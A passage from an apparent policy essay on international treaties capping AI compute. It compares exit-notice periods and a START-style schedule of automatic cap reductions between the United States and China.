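How hard it is to leave probably matters as much as the voting rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Finke recommends only 4 months' notice, so that members can respond if an outside state starts to catch up. That is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. An easy exit makes a state more willing to sign without a veto,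 but it also lets the state threaten to leave whenever the cap is due to fall.

Governments could instead consent once, at the start. The United States and China could agree that the cap would fall by a set amount each year unless both of them voted to stop it. Neither could then block a cut alone, though together they could still keep the cap loose. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to nuclear weapons. It scheduled reductions in stages over seven years, with no new vote at each stage, and both sides met the final deadline in December 2001. But START's negotiators knew how many warheads and missiles each stage would remove, while the negotiators of a compute treaty would have to guess how fast algorithms would improve.
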